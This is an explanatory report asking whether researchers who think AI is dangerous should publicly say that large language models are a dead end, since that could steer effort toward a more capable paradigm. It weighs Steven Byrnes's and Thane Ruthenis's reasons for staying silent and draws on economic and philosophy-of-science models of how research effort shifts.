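# Does Correcting AI Researchers' Mistaken Paradigms Speed Up Dangerous AI?

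## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have never agreed on how to build machines that match human abilities. Most of the money now goes into large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but a minority of researchers think this approach will fall short of general intelligence. Some of that minority also think that a system more capable than people could do catastrophic harm, and that nobody yet knows how to make one safe. Scientists would normally explain in public why they think an approach is mistaken, but these researchers have a reason not to, because the people they correct might switch to something that works.

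Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI systems, expects that LLMs will never amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can carry out large projects without human help. In a 2025 comment, he explained why he seldom argues the point. If the other person is unworried about the danger and wants superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as fast as possible, Byrnes would rather not dissuade them from "working on the wrong thing". Does dangerous AI arrive sooner when a critic publicly tells AI researchers that their approach is mistaken? If it might, how much should the critic say?

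This report uses "safety-minded critic" to mean someone who believes both that advanced AI is a serious danger and that a leading approach to building it is mistaken. Many people hold only one of these beliefs. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is probably the best-known critic of LLMs, yet Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. LeCun wants researchers to change course and has no reason to keep quiet. By contrast, Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, guessed that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a continuous path to superintelligence. If that is roughly right, safety-minded critics are a small group.

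### The approaches in dispute

In symbolic AI, programmers represent knowledge as explicit symbols and write rules for reasoning with them. A medical program might have hundreds of rules, such as that a fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis, and reach a diagnosis by chaining them together. Anyone can read the rules and see why the program gave its answer. But somebody has to write every rule, including those that people follow without being able to state them.

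Connectionism builds AI from networks of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learn from examples. When the network makes a mistake, a training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights. What the network learns is spread across the weights, which makes it hard to read. The idea goes back to the 1940s, lost favour around 1970 and revived in the 1980s. Its modern form is deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers detect edges and whose deeper layers combine those edges into faces.

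An LLM is a very large network of this kind. Developers first train it to predict a huge amount of text from across the internet, which is called pre-training. In post-training they refine it, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that pass an automatic check in mathematics or programming. Nearly all LLMs use a design called the transformer, which helps the model give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. Many recent LLMs also write out intermediate steps before they answer.

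Scaling means improving a model by making it larger and training it on more data with more computing power. Larger training runs produced most of the past decade's gains, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but by early 2026 more of the improvement was coming from post-training and from computing power spent while a model works on a problem. Doubt about scaling is therefore narrower than doubt about LLMs. *AMI not AGI?* (2025), a post on the blog Language Log, quotes LeCun as saying that human-level AI will not come from "just scaling up LLMs". A researcher could accept that statement and keep working on LLMs. Byrnes also rules out post-training, other kinds of data and any software that developers might wrap around the model.

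### Paradigms and dead ends

In this report, a paradigm is a shared approach to building AI, with its own methods, assumptions and measures of success. The term can be broad or narrow. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, applies it both to transformer-based LLMs, which he dates to nine years ago, and to deep learning as a whole, which he dates to sixteen years ago. LeCun rejects the LLM paradigm but stays within deep learning, since the systems he prefers are also deep neural networks. Byrnes suspects that the route to AGI may lie outside deep learning. The difference matters for predicting how researchers will respond, because a person who moves from text-trained networks to video-trained ones keeps most of their skills, software and chips.

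Even "LLMs will not get there" can cover several claims, each of which would lead researchers to try something different. A commenter on Byrnes's earlier post, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), distinguished some of them. One is that making today's models bigger would not be enough. Another is that any transformer that learns by modelling language would fail, but one with a different training objective would succeed. A third is that the transformer is the problem, and a language model with another architecture would succeed.

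Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. The definition is based on the work's purpose because labels can mislead. Byrnes complains that people looking for a more powerful successor to LLMs often describe their projects with words that sound like safety, such as "robustness" and "controllability".

A dead end is a paradigm that will not reach a stated goal however much effort goes into it, so a paradigm can be a dead end for one goal and not for another. In a June 2026 update to his 2023 post, Byrnes compared LLMs to chess engines. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, which easily beats Stockfish 16, and the series shows no sign of levelling off. Chess engines are still not going to take over the world. Their paradigm is a dead end for general intelligence, even though it keeps producing better chess.

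Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported LeCun's similar view that LLMs are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. Nearly a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, so LLMs are not a commercial dead end. A company that mainly wants to sell software may have little reason to care whether its paradigm can lead to AGI.

Steady improvement in LLMs does not refute a critic of this kind unless the improvement bears on the goal. A critic who leaves the goal vague, as "real intelligence" does, can never be proved wrong. Byrnes gives an example that could in principle prove him wrong: an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and builds it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human intervention. His 2023 post also allows for a weaker claim, that LLM progress may slow down so much that some other approach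 gets there first. Strictly, that would make LLMs slow rather than a dead end, but the difference matters little for when dangerous AI arrives.

### Verdict, reasons, alternative

A correction is a public statement, with or without reasons, that a paradigm is mistaken. It can reveal up to three things, which a hypothetical example helps distinguish.

Suppose every major laboratory is trying to build a robot that can keep house by filming millions of hours of people doing chores and training robots to copy the films. A critic thinks the method is hopeless. If she says only that it will never produce a robot that can keep house in a home it has not seen before, she has given her verdict. Researchers who trust her judgement now know to look elsewhere, but not where, and those who do not trust her have nothing to check.

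Now suppose she adds her reasons. The films show people doing chores well. A robot that grips a glass slightly wrong is in a situation that no film covers, so its next movement is worse, and the errors build up until it drops the glass. Other researchers can test this explanation without taking her word for it. They also learn from it that whatever comes next must let the robot recover from its own mistakes.

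Finally, she might suggest an alternative that a laboratory could start on the next morning, which is to let the robots practise in simulated homes. There they can break ten thousand glasses without doing any real damage and learn from each one.

These levels can overlap. An engineer who hears that the robots never see their own mistakes will soon think of showing them some, so in this case the reasons reveal most of the alternative. In other cases, a critic may understand exactly why a method fails but have no idea what would replace it.

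LeCun has disclosed all three. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience the industry has staked hundreds of billions of dollars on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, and that this is "complete BS". His main reason was that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their own actions. He proposed world models as an alternative, which take the present state of the world and an imagined action, predict the resulting state, and use such predictions to plan. In a talk the year before, he had advised researchers, "Don't Work on LLMs".

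Byrnes, by contrast, says publicly that LLMs are the wrong class of algorithm and that he expects their successor to resemble the human brain's learning algorithm, but he gives only part of his reasoning. A critic can evidently state a conclusion and a rough direction while withholding much of the reasoning that connects them.

### What a correction can set in motion

Redirected effort is the researchers, money or computing power that move to another paradigm because of a correction. It is hard to measure because one has to show that the correction caused the move. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised more than $1 billion in 2026 to develop world models, and Brown University took this as a sign that investors were coming to agree with him. Some may have been, but others may have been backing a famous scientist with a product to build, and would have invested even if he had never criticized LLMs.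 The sum is in any case small compared with the hundreds of billions that LeCun says depend on the rival approach.

Counterfactual speed-up is how much sooner a capability arrives than it would have without the correction. It equals T₀ − T₁, where T₀ is the arrival time without the correction and T₁ is the arrival time with it. If the critic's objection brings the housekeeping robot forward from 2040 to 2037, her speed-up is three years. But if a second critic was about to make the same objection, and the robot would have arrived in 2038 anyway, the first critic's speed-up is one year. If the laboratories were about to find the fault themselves, her speed-up is zero, even if her objection redirects a great deal of their effort. It is negative if they abandon the films for something worse.

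Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information need not include technical detail. Bostrom uses the term "idea hazard" for cases where a general idea is enough, such as the thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which a suitably prepared developer could take from there. A critic's reasons for thinking a paradigm mistaken, or a one-sentence alternative to it, could be hazardous in the same way. Byrnes used the shortened form "infohazard" in 2023 to explain why he found it difficult to argue publicly about the limits of LLMs. Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to say it. Bostrom expressly left aside how common such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information.

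### Inventing, publicising and misleading

People can hasten or delay AI by other kinds of speech and publication, and it is easy to mistake these for corrections.

Publishing a better method is invention, and it may involve no criticism of anything. The abstract of the 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2, a system from LeCun's side of the dispute, describes training on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, after which robot arms in two laboratories could pick up and place objects. The abstract, which *AMI not AGI?* reprints in full, contains no verdict on LLMs, and the researchers even combined their system with one to answer questions about videos. An inventor also gives other laboratories more than a critic who names an alternative, because a working system is evidence that the idea succeeds. In the robot example, the critic recommends simulated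 homes, which may turn out badly. If she publishes the simulator and a robot trained in it, other laboratories can adopt the approach without taking that risk.

Publicising AI in general affects how much effort the field attracts more than which paradigm that effort goes to. When the head of an AI company warns that the technology could kill everyone, listeners learn that well-informed people consider it enormously powerful, but not whether LLMs are the right way to build it. Some may then decide to invest in AI or to regulate it. Bostrom calls this danger an attention hazard, a risk created by drawing attention to something powerful even when the facts are already public. A famous critic's correction can also create this hazard as a side effect if it makes a neglected paradigm fashionable.

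Misleading researchers is different from withholding criticism. A critic who keeps quiet leaves them with the beliefs they already have, while one who praises the filmed chores but thinks them useless, or recommends a replacement she expects to fail, gives them false beliefs. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it can support an argument for withholding, but an argument for deception would need further premises. Byrnes mostly declines to argue with LLM researchers, but he does not mislead them, because he says in print that they are not on the right track.

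## The argument for staying silent

Byrnes has only sketched his reasons for not arguing with LLM researchers. Written out in full, the argument for silence has five premises:

1. Much capability research goes into a paradigm that will not produce dangerous AI, and the critic knows it.
2. A public correction would move a meaningful share of that effort to other paradigms.
3. Enough of the redirected effort would reach a more effective paradigm.
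4. If dangerous AI arrives sooner by that route, catastrophe becomes more likely.
5. The good that the correction does is smaller than this harm.

Together these premises imply that the critic should keep quiet, and the conclusion depends on all of them. If LLMs can produce dangerous AI, a critic who talks people out of building them delays the danger. If researchers ignore her, speaking does no harm. If they listen but split up into projects that work even less well, progress slows, which she has reason to welcome. A more effective paradigm might also be easier to make safe, in which case reaching it early would be good. And even if a correction made dangerous AI arrive sooner, it could still be worth making if it helped other people prepare for the right kind of system.

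### How quickly confidence falls

Someone can find most of these premises plausible and still have little reason to believe the conclusion. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Chance that all are true so far |
|---|---|---|
| The paradigm will not produce dangerous AI, and the critic knows it | 70% | 70% |
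| A correction moves a meaningful share of effort | 40% | 28% |
| Enough of that effort reaches a better paradigm | 50% | 14% |
| Arriving sooner makes catastrophe more likely | 70% | 9.8% |
| The good done is smaller than the harm | 60% | 5.9% |

This critic thinks three of the five premises are more likely true than false and has no strong doubts about the other two, but she is only 6% confident that all five are true. If she were 80% confident in each premise, that figure would be 33%, and at 90% it would be 59%. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, she would have to be about 98% sure of each premise.

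The premises are not independent, so the probability of each should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. A critic whose reasons are good enough to persuade researchers has probably also told them something useful about what to try next. Ignoring this would make the estimated chance of their reaching a better paradigm too low.

Even a critic with low confidence in the chain may have reason to stay silent, because a small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh a certain benefit. Suppose that whenever the first four premises hold, her correction raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. She gives those four a 9.8% chance, so on average the correction adds about a tenth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that is about eight million expected deaths, which better software could hardly make up for. But the correction might also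 lead more safety researchers to work on the right kind of system. If that lowered the risk by two-tenths of a percentage point, she should speak. One percentage point is also a high estimate for a single critic's effect, since she might bring a technology forward by days rather than years.

### What Byrnes says and what he keeps back

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes wrote that LLMs would not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", and that he would not argue for this belief there. When a reader asked what the fundamental obstacle was, he linked only to a comment with part of his thinking. In June 2026 he said that he had never published his full case against LLMs and was not planning to, although pieces of it are scattered through his posts and comments.

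He gave his reasons in a footnote to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). He has ideas about what powerful AI requires and why LLMs lack it. If the ideas are wrong, he writes, "it's just as well that I don't spread them". If they are right, spreading them could make transformative AI (AI that would radically change the world) arrive "marginally sooner". He grants that sharing them would have benefits but thinks the drawbacks mostly outweigh them.

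The footnote oversimplifies the case where Byrnes is wrong. If LLMs do lead to dangerous AI, and he persuaded capability researchers that they don't, he would be drawing people away from the dangerous approach, which anyone who wants more time should count as a benefit. So a critic's doubt about her own verdict weakens the case for keeping it from capability researchers. If researchers listen to her, a critic who is 60% sure of being right has a 60% chance of speeding up the field, but also a 40% chance of slowing it down.

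Byrnes does have doubts. In one comment he said that LeCun and other prominent critics speak with "supremely high confidence and swagger", while his own attitude was "well, who knows, I guess". The person he was answering thought it quite possible that LLMs would fall short, but doubted that anyone could know this yet. A very large LLM might be clumsy but just good enough to design a better kind of AI within a year or two. Work on LLMs would then lead to dangerous AI even if no LLM were ever dangerous itself. Byrnes disagrees, because he expects LLMs to help with such research only as ordinary software tools do. Other sceptics have changed their minds. One forum member conceded a bet about LLM progress after seeing a score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and now thinks that very short timelines are more likely than not.

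Byrnes's view of the field helps explain why he reaches the same verdict for different reasons. He thinks that progress towards AGI depends mainly on researchers who play with small "toy models" and publish the results openly, and he guesses that training an AGI could take about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides. If so, a correction might do harm by influencing a few dozen capable people, even if it didn't move billions of dollars. His account of what powerful AI requires could help those already working on alternatives, who don't need him to tell them that LLMs will fail.

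He has made at least one exception. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, published in March 2026, Byrnes argued openly that LLMs have a limit in continual learning, which means going on learning after training, as a person does in a new job. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so anything it picks up later has to come from the text in front of it. Byrnes imagined developers training an LLM on data with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicted that it could not build on the subject, however many notes it wrote to itself. A human student changes as she reads, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth, whereas the LLM reads every sentence, including its own notes, with the same weights as before.

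Readers soon proposed ways around the problem. One suggested letting the model learn something from its text and then training the lesson into the weights, but added that there was a limit to how far they wanted to go "brainstorming capabilities improvements". Another asked what would happen if the first layer of the network could look back at the last layer's output from the previous step. The exchange probably did little to speed anything up, though, because other researchers were already working on the limitation that Byrnes described. A third reader pointed to work that the company Sakana had published a month earlier on turning new documents into quick updates to a model's weights.

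### Ruthenis and the case for scaling

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), goes further than Byrnes. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (15 December 2023), he argued that developers could make LLMs a thousand times larger without endangering the world. He thinks LLMs are safe because they cannot plan and scheme as people do, and that this inability also keeps them from matching human intelligence. On this view, anyone who gave them human-level intelligence would also remove what makes them safe.

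A commenter concluded from this that people who fear a new, more dangerous kind of AI should help LLMs succeed commercially. In the commenter's example, an economy has 26 tasks, labelled A to Z from easiest to hardest. LLMs can learn to do A to Q, but R to Z require the new kind of AI. Once LLMs do the easy tasks cheaply, the inventor of the new kind can no longer earn money from those tasks while working up to the hard ones. The commenter also suggested taxing basic AI research heavily and applications more lightly.

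Ruthenis replied that he "pretty much" agreed. He wrote that scale "is safe, and should be encouraged", but that new theoretical research was dangerous and that governments should ban or discourage it. On this view, the critic has a reason both to keep quiet about LLMs' weaknesses and to promote LLMs.

The commenter saw a weakness in the proposal, since commercial success could also create excitement about AI and draw scientists from other fields into basic research. Another reader agreed that LLMs were not dangerous but expected developers to turn them into dangerous agents fairly easily by adding memory and the ability to direct their own learning. If so, every improvement to LLMs also helps build the dangerous system, and the critic has no safe paradigm to protect.

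Ruthenis also does not expect the major laboratories to stay with LLMs. They want AGI, so he thinks they will eventually move on whatever critics say, and silence could only delay the move. His main worry is a researcher who correctly concludes that LLMs are safe, later finds a small change that removes one of their limitations, and does not notice that the change also removes the safety. A public warning that removing the limitation also removes the safety might prevent this mistake, whereas silence would not. The warning would not have to hint at how to make the change.

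Four days later, Ruthenis proposed a broader rule of silence in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*. An "exfohazard" is information that is harmless for one person to know but dangerous once widely known. His main example is an insight into how to make AI more capable. Safety researchers disagree about which insights are dangerous. Ruthenis argued that if each of them shares whatever they consider harmless, the truly dangerous ideas will get out too, because the correct view of the danger probably looks unconvincing to most people. He therefore asked researchers to keep a colleague's worrying idea private even when they think the worry is mistaken. Under this rule, people who reject the five premises would also stay silent. One reader called it a terrible policy because someone considers almost any idea dangerous.

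Ruthenis has not kept quiet about LLMs himself. In March 2025 he published *A Bear Case*, a pessimistic forecast of their progress. He argues that they do best on problems close to their training data, and on open-ended ones where the user reads good sense into the answers. He gave some of the reasons for his pessimism but said little about what to build instead, and he may have thought that made the forecast safe to publish. But a laboratory that believed it would have reason to start looking for another paradigm, which is what he hoped to discourage in 2023.

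### Hype as protection

If correcting a mistaken paradigm is dangerous, exaggerating its promise might make everyone safer. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* asked whether efforts to "hype up LLMs" were helping to delay AGI. The commenter quoted François Chollet, an AI researcher who also doubts LLMs, as saying that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years.

Chollet gave two causes: OpenAI prompted the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and it set off a burst of excitement about LLMs that "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Secrecy would slow researchers down whichever paradigm they were following, so only the second cause supports the idea that hype about a mistaken paradigm protects people. His estimate is an informal guess, and he did not say how many of the years he attributed to each cause.

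Byrnes thinks the next paradigm will struggle to attract money or attention until it can do things that LLMs cannot, which fits the claim that hype keeps resources away from the alternatives. But hype also brings money and students into AI as a whole, and some of both will end up going to other approaches. It also pays for chips. If a new paradigm could run on them, they would create an overhang, meaning unused potential that lets progress jump once somebody finds the missing idea. Hype delays dangerous AI only if it keeps more effort away from the alternatives than it eventually brings to them.

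The same reasoning made Byrnes wary of the pause in training the largest models that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for in 2023. He thought a pause would probably be good if LLMs would lead to transformative AI, and probably counterproductive if a very different approach would. He guessed that scaling and the search for better algorithms compete for effort, so laboratories forbidden to scale would search harder. He preferred to ask researchers not to publish their most important insights, though he doubted that this would gain much time.

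### Other voices

Several people share Byrnes's reluctance. Under his 2023 post, one reader who agreed that LLMs would fall short said they did not want to say much about why. In 2026 another wrote that AGI still needed a breakthrough in "flobination" or "grinkling", which are made-up words. This writer believes that nobody can ever reliably control AGI, and so deliberately never names what current systems lack. They compared this to keeping quiet about a security flaw that nobody can fix.

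Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers on the dangers of AI, may be another safety-minded critic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default. Byrnes put Yudkowsky among the people who think AI is very likely to kill everyone but are only moderately confident that the AI responsible will be an LLM. Byrnes urged them to make that distinction clearer in public, not to hide their doubts about LLMs.

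Byrnes's reason was that many people take the failure of LLMs as proof that there is nothing to fear. His example was the blogger Sarah Constantin, who titled a post "Why I am not an AI doomer" even though she agreed that AGI would by default kill everyone and doubted only that it would come soon or from scaling LLMs. Safety-minded critics can correct this misunderstanding by explaining that LLMs will fall short and that the danger remains. They can do so without revealing what would work better.

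*Just pivot to AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to doubt that arguments move researchers much. Its author recalls that the evidence for scaling was public, but that Meta's AI researchers were not convinced until ChatGPT, and that Google DeepMind had also expected to need many fundamental advances. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns an argument for a paradigm rather than a correction of one. But if public evidence for a method that worked did not persuade major laboratories, a critic's unproven objection to a profitable method might not persuade them either.

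### Keeping safety researchers where they are

Byrnes also avoids arguing about LLMs because he would "feel bad" about dissuading safety researchers who are preparing for the possibility that LLMs will become dangerous. He considers their work reasonable, because he is not very sure that LLMs won't become dangerous. He called the group doing this work "already-pathetically-small" and did not want to enlarge his own camp by drawing people out of it. Another forum member told a sceptic much the same thing, writing that it was important for somebody to plan for the failure of LLMs, but that the outlook would be worse if most alignment researchers began to discount them.

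This reason requires only that safety researchers might listen, that LLMs might be dangerous after all, and that work on making them safe would help in that case. It does not depend on any of the five premises, so it would hold even if every capability researcher ignored the critic, no better paradigm existed, or the next paradigm turned out to be perfectly safe.

Doubt also affects the two arguments differently. Let *p* be the critic's probability that LLMs will never produce dangerous AI. As *p* falls, the five-premise argument gets weaker because its first premise becomes less likely. The worry about safety researchers gets stronger because the chance that somebody will need their work on LLMs is 1 − *p*, which is 10% for a critic who is 90% sure and 40% for one who is 60% sure. A critic who seriously doubts her verdict therefore has less reason to hide it from the people building AI and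 more reason to be careful about pressing it on safety researchers.

Being careful has a downside if she is right. Byrnes believes people need to prepare for the next paradigm while it still looks obscure and irrelevant, and he thinks nearly everyone in AI safety is assuming LLMs will lead to dangerous AI. By his own account, each researcher he doesn't correct is probably preparing for the wrong kind of AI. He compromises by telling them what he expects and why they should plan for it too, without trying to convince them that LLMs will fail.

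## Models of where research effort goes after a correction

The second and third premises of the argument for silence concern how many researchers leave the paradigm after hearing a correction, and where they go. Economists and philosophers of science have built models of how researchers choose between rival approaches. None of these models contains a critic, but each includes something that a critic's words would affect. How much those words would change researchers' choices depends heavily on which model comes closest to AI research.

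### Prices, markets and a head start

Directed technical change is the economic theory of why research effort goes into one technology and not another. Its basic claim is that inventors work on what they expect to be most profitable. For example, while energy prices were stable, new air conditioners mostly got cheaper, but after oil prices jumped, they became more energy-efficient.

In *Directed technical change*, Acemoglu (2002) identified two main forces that pull inventors in opposite directions. The price effect draws them towards technologies that use scarce resources, because what those technologies produce sells at a high price. The market-size effect draws them towards technologies that use abundant resources, because an invention then has more users.

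Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied the theory to clean and dirty energy. In their model, each scientist chooses one of the two sectors and tries to improve a machine used there. A scientist who succeeds holds a patent on the better machine for one period. If we call the technologies A and B instead of dirty and clean, a scientist who wants to make money compares them like this:

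expected profit from B ÷ expected profit from A =
(chance of success in B ÷ chance of success in A)
× (price of B's output ÷ price of A's output)^(1/(1−α))
× (workers in B ÷ workers in A)
× (productivity of B ÷ productivity of A)

If the result is above 1, the scientist chooses B. The second line is the price effect. The third is the market-size effect, since more workers in a sector means more customers for its machines. The last line is there because scientists build on earlier work, and making an excellent machine 10% better is worth more than making a poor one 10% better. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of machines, as opposed to labour, in production.

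As an invented example, suppose A is ten times as productive as B, α is one third, and the elasticity of substitution is 2.5. This elasticity means that when A's output becomes 1% more expensive relative to B's, buyers use 2.5% more of B's relative to A's. The productivity term is then 1/10, and the price term is 10 because B's output is scarce and expensive, so the two cancel out. That leaves the market-size term, which is 1/10 because most buyers have switched to A's cheaper output and A employs ten times as many workers. If projects in A and B are equally likely to succeed, a project in B has a tenth of the expected profit of one in A.

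Every scientist therefore chooses A. Only A improves, so a year later the gap is wider and scientists have more reason to choose A. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that this continues forever if the two outputs are close enough substitutes and A starts far enough ahead.

A correction would change the first term. The model treats the chances of success as known constants, but real researchers have to estimate them. Suppose a critic convinces everyone that projects in A are only half as likely to succeed as they had thought. The ratio rises from 1/10 to 1/5, and nobody moves. Researchers would move only if she convinced them that A's projects had less than a tenth of the chance they had assumed, and then they would all move at once. If buyers switched between the two more readily, with an elasticity of 4, she would have to cut the estimate to about a hundredth of its original value. Most corrections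 therefore have no effect in this model, although a very persuasive one redirects the whole field.

A critic may not change the first term even if everybody believes her. That term is the chance that the next project will improve a product, and she is arguing that the paradigm will never reach a distant goal. An engineer can accept that LLMs will never become AGI and still expect next year's LLMs to write better software. The scientists in the model are especially short-sighted because their patents last one period, so they gain nothing from a paradigm's prospects twenty years ahead. Real researchers and investors sometimes think that far ahead, so a correction could affect them more than it affects these scientists.

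In the model, a temporary push can have permanent effects if it lasts long enough. Suppose a year of research by everyone makes the chosen technology 10% more productive. With the numbers above, total output is the sum of the two productivities and starts at 11. A year's work on A adds 1, and a year's work on B adds 0.1. If a government paid everyone to work on B, they would need eight years to add as much as one year on A would have added. B would catch up after about 25 years, and scientists would then stay with it without a subsidy. If the subsidy ended after five years, they would go back to A. A critic pays nobody, so her influence lasts only as long as people believe her. Delay also makes the switch harder, because each year of work on A widens the gap that B has to close.

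Two of the model's assumptions overstate how likely researchers are to stay with A. The first is that progress in A does not help B. This is reasonable for oil and solar power but less so for neural networks, where a new paradigm may be able to use the old one's chips and software. The second is that researchers do not compete with each other. Each scientist who chooses A gets a separate machine to improve, so the nine-hundredth has the same prospects as the first. If they were all competing for a single prize, newcomers would have a reason to work on something else.

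### Scientists competing for one prize

Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, which everyone agrees is the more promising method, or guess its structure by building models. If each chemist picks the more promising method, they all use X-rays, and if X-rays don't work on this molecule, they never find the structure.

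Kitcher gave each method a maximum chance of success, which it approaches as more people work on it. In one version the chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the maximum, n is the number of people and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose N people are split between two methods with maximum chances p₁ and p₂, and at most one method works. The best number to assign to the first is then (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k. With 1,000 chemists, a maximum chance of 60% for X-rays and 30% for model-building, and k = 0.01, the formula assigns 535 people to X-rays and 465 to models, although X-rays are twice as promising. The community then has an 89% chance of success. If everybody used X-rays, the chance would be 60%, because the first few hundred people already bring that method close to its maximum.

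Chemists seeking recognition and money can divide themselves between the two methods almost as well as a planner could divide them. If the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer, a crowded method becomes unattractive. Chemists then switch until both methods give each person the same chance of winning, which happens when the share using the first is about p₁ ÷ (p₁ + p₂). In this example, two-thirds of them use X-rays, and the community's chance of success is still 89%.

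A correction moves researchers much more gradually in Kitcher's model than in the energy model. Suppose 900 of 1,000 AI researchers work on paradigm A and 100 on B. If they have divided themselves as Kitcher's prize-seekers do, they must think A's prospects are nine times as good as B's. A critic who persuaded them to cut their estimate for A by about a third would move 45 people to B. In the energy model, with A ten times as productive, the same loss of confidence would move nobody. The effect of a correction therefore depends heavily on whether AI researchers behave more like prize-seekers or like inventors serving a market. A company selling chatbots is closer to the inventors, while a scientist who wants to be the first to build AGI is closer to the prize-seekers.

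Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass. Suppose a method reaches its maximum chance of success with 200 people. By his formula, 100 people give it half of that chance and 50 give it about 16%, but one person gives it less than 0.01%. Someone who left the popular method on their own would be wasting their time, even if their doubts about it were right. In a large field, everyone can get stuck on one method for this reason. Kitcher's remedy was for a laboratory director to change direction and take the graduate students along. If the next AI paradigm needs a critical mass, whether a critic convinces someone who can move a whole group matters more than how many people the critic convinces.

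Kitcher asked how a community can find the truth, so he was glad that a few stubborn people kept unpopular theories alive. For example, the geologist Alexander du Toit defended continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physics seemed to rule it out, and the theory turned out to be right. A safety-minded critic who fears the discovery itself has to draw the opposite conclusion from the model. She would consider it safest for 1,000 researchers to crowd onto a method that cannot work, and her main worry would be someone like du Toit working quietly on the right one.

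### When everyone hears the same news

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is, but real researchers have to find out by trying, and they learn from one another's results. Kevin Zollman, another philosopher of science, used computer simulations to study how much researchers should share. Each simulated scientist used whichever of two methods currently looked better, observed how well it did and passed the result on to some or all of the others. Scientists arranged in a ring, where each saw the results of only two neighbours, settled on the better method more often than scientists who saw everyone's results.

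The reason is that a good method can give bad results at first by chance. If everyone sees those results, everyone drops the method, and nobody is left to discover that the results were misleading. In the ring, results spread slowly enough that some people keep using the method. Stubbornness can also keep a method in use. When Zollman gave the scientists very strong opinions at the outset, those who shared everything did best, because as a group they kept using both methods until a lot of evidence had come in. But stubborn scientists who shared little often failed to agree.

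Zollman's historical example was the peptic ulcer. Bacteria cause most of these ulcers, but for decades doctors blamed stomach acid. According to the usual story, many researchers suspected bacteria until 1954, when a doctor named Palmer examined 1,180 people and found none in their stomachs. He had used a stain unsuitable for these bacteria, but his study was so widely read that the field gave up on the bacterial explanation for about thirty years.

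Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the text of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers, published in the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained "acid" or a word derived from it. Researchers had evidently lost interest in bacteria before Palmer's study appeared. Radomski and colleagues add that other real examples are hard to find, partly because a widely read mistake has more readers who might notice it. They regard Zollman's result as something that can happen, and leave open how often it does in real science.

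If it does happen in AI, a famous critic's correction could make the error bigger in either direction. She might break up a consensus that formed too early around a dead end or, if she is wrong, persuade a whole field to drop the approach that works, which would delay dangerous AI far more than a few departures would. Wu and O'Connor (2023) note in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps scientists from agreeing too soon can also stop them from promptly adopting a successful theory. Someone who wants AI to arrive later might count that delay as an advantage.

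### Firms that hide their dead ends

In the models so far, researchers share what they know or at least have no reason to hide it, but companies often do have a reason. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013 working paper, published in a journal in 2016) models two firms that each prefer to let the other waste time.

Both firms start on a risky line of research, such as a new kind of drug, which may lead to a large prize or may be a dead end. A second line offers a smaller prize but is certain to work eventually. The first firm to finish a line takes its whole prize. Success is public, because the winner needs a patent, but neither firm can see which line the other is working on or whether the other has hit a dead end. A firm that leaves a line cannot go back to it.

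Suppose one firm discovers that the risky line of research is a dead end. If it tells its rival, both will turn to the certain line and compete for the smaller prize, so it does better to keep quiet and work on that line alone while the rival continues with the risky one. In equilibrium, where neither firm could do better by changing its plan, both start on the risky line, and whichever finds a dead end switches without telling the other. The first source of waste is the rival's continued work on a line that the other firm knows is useless.

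The second source is giving up too early. A good discovery would have led to a patent, so a rival's long silence suggests to a firm that the rival has found a dead end and moved on. If the firm's initial confidence in the risky line is μ and its rival finishes a line at an average rate of λ per month, its confidence after *t* months of silence is μ ÷ (1 + (1 − μ)λ*t*). Akcigit and Liu chose numbers to resemble drug research, with an initial confidence of 17% and a rate of 6.5% a month for the stronger firm. After 36 months, the weaker firm's confidence is below 6% and it abandons the risky line, even though the line may be good. The stronger firm can infer less from its slower rival's silence, so it continues until it has its own result.

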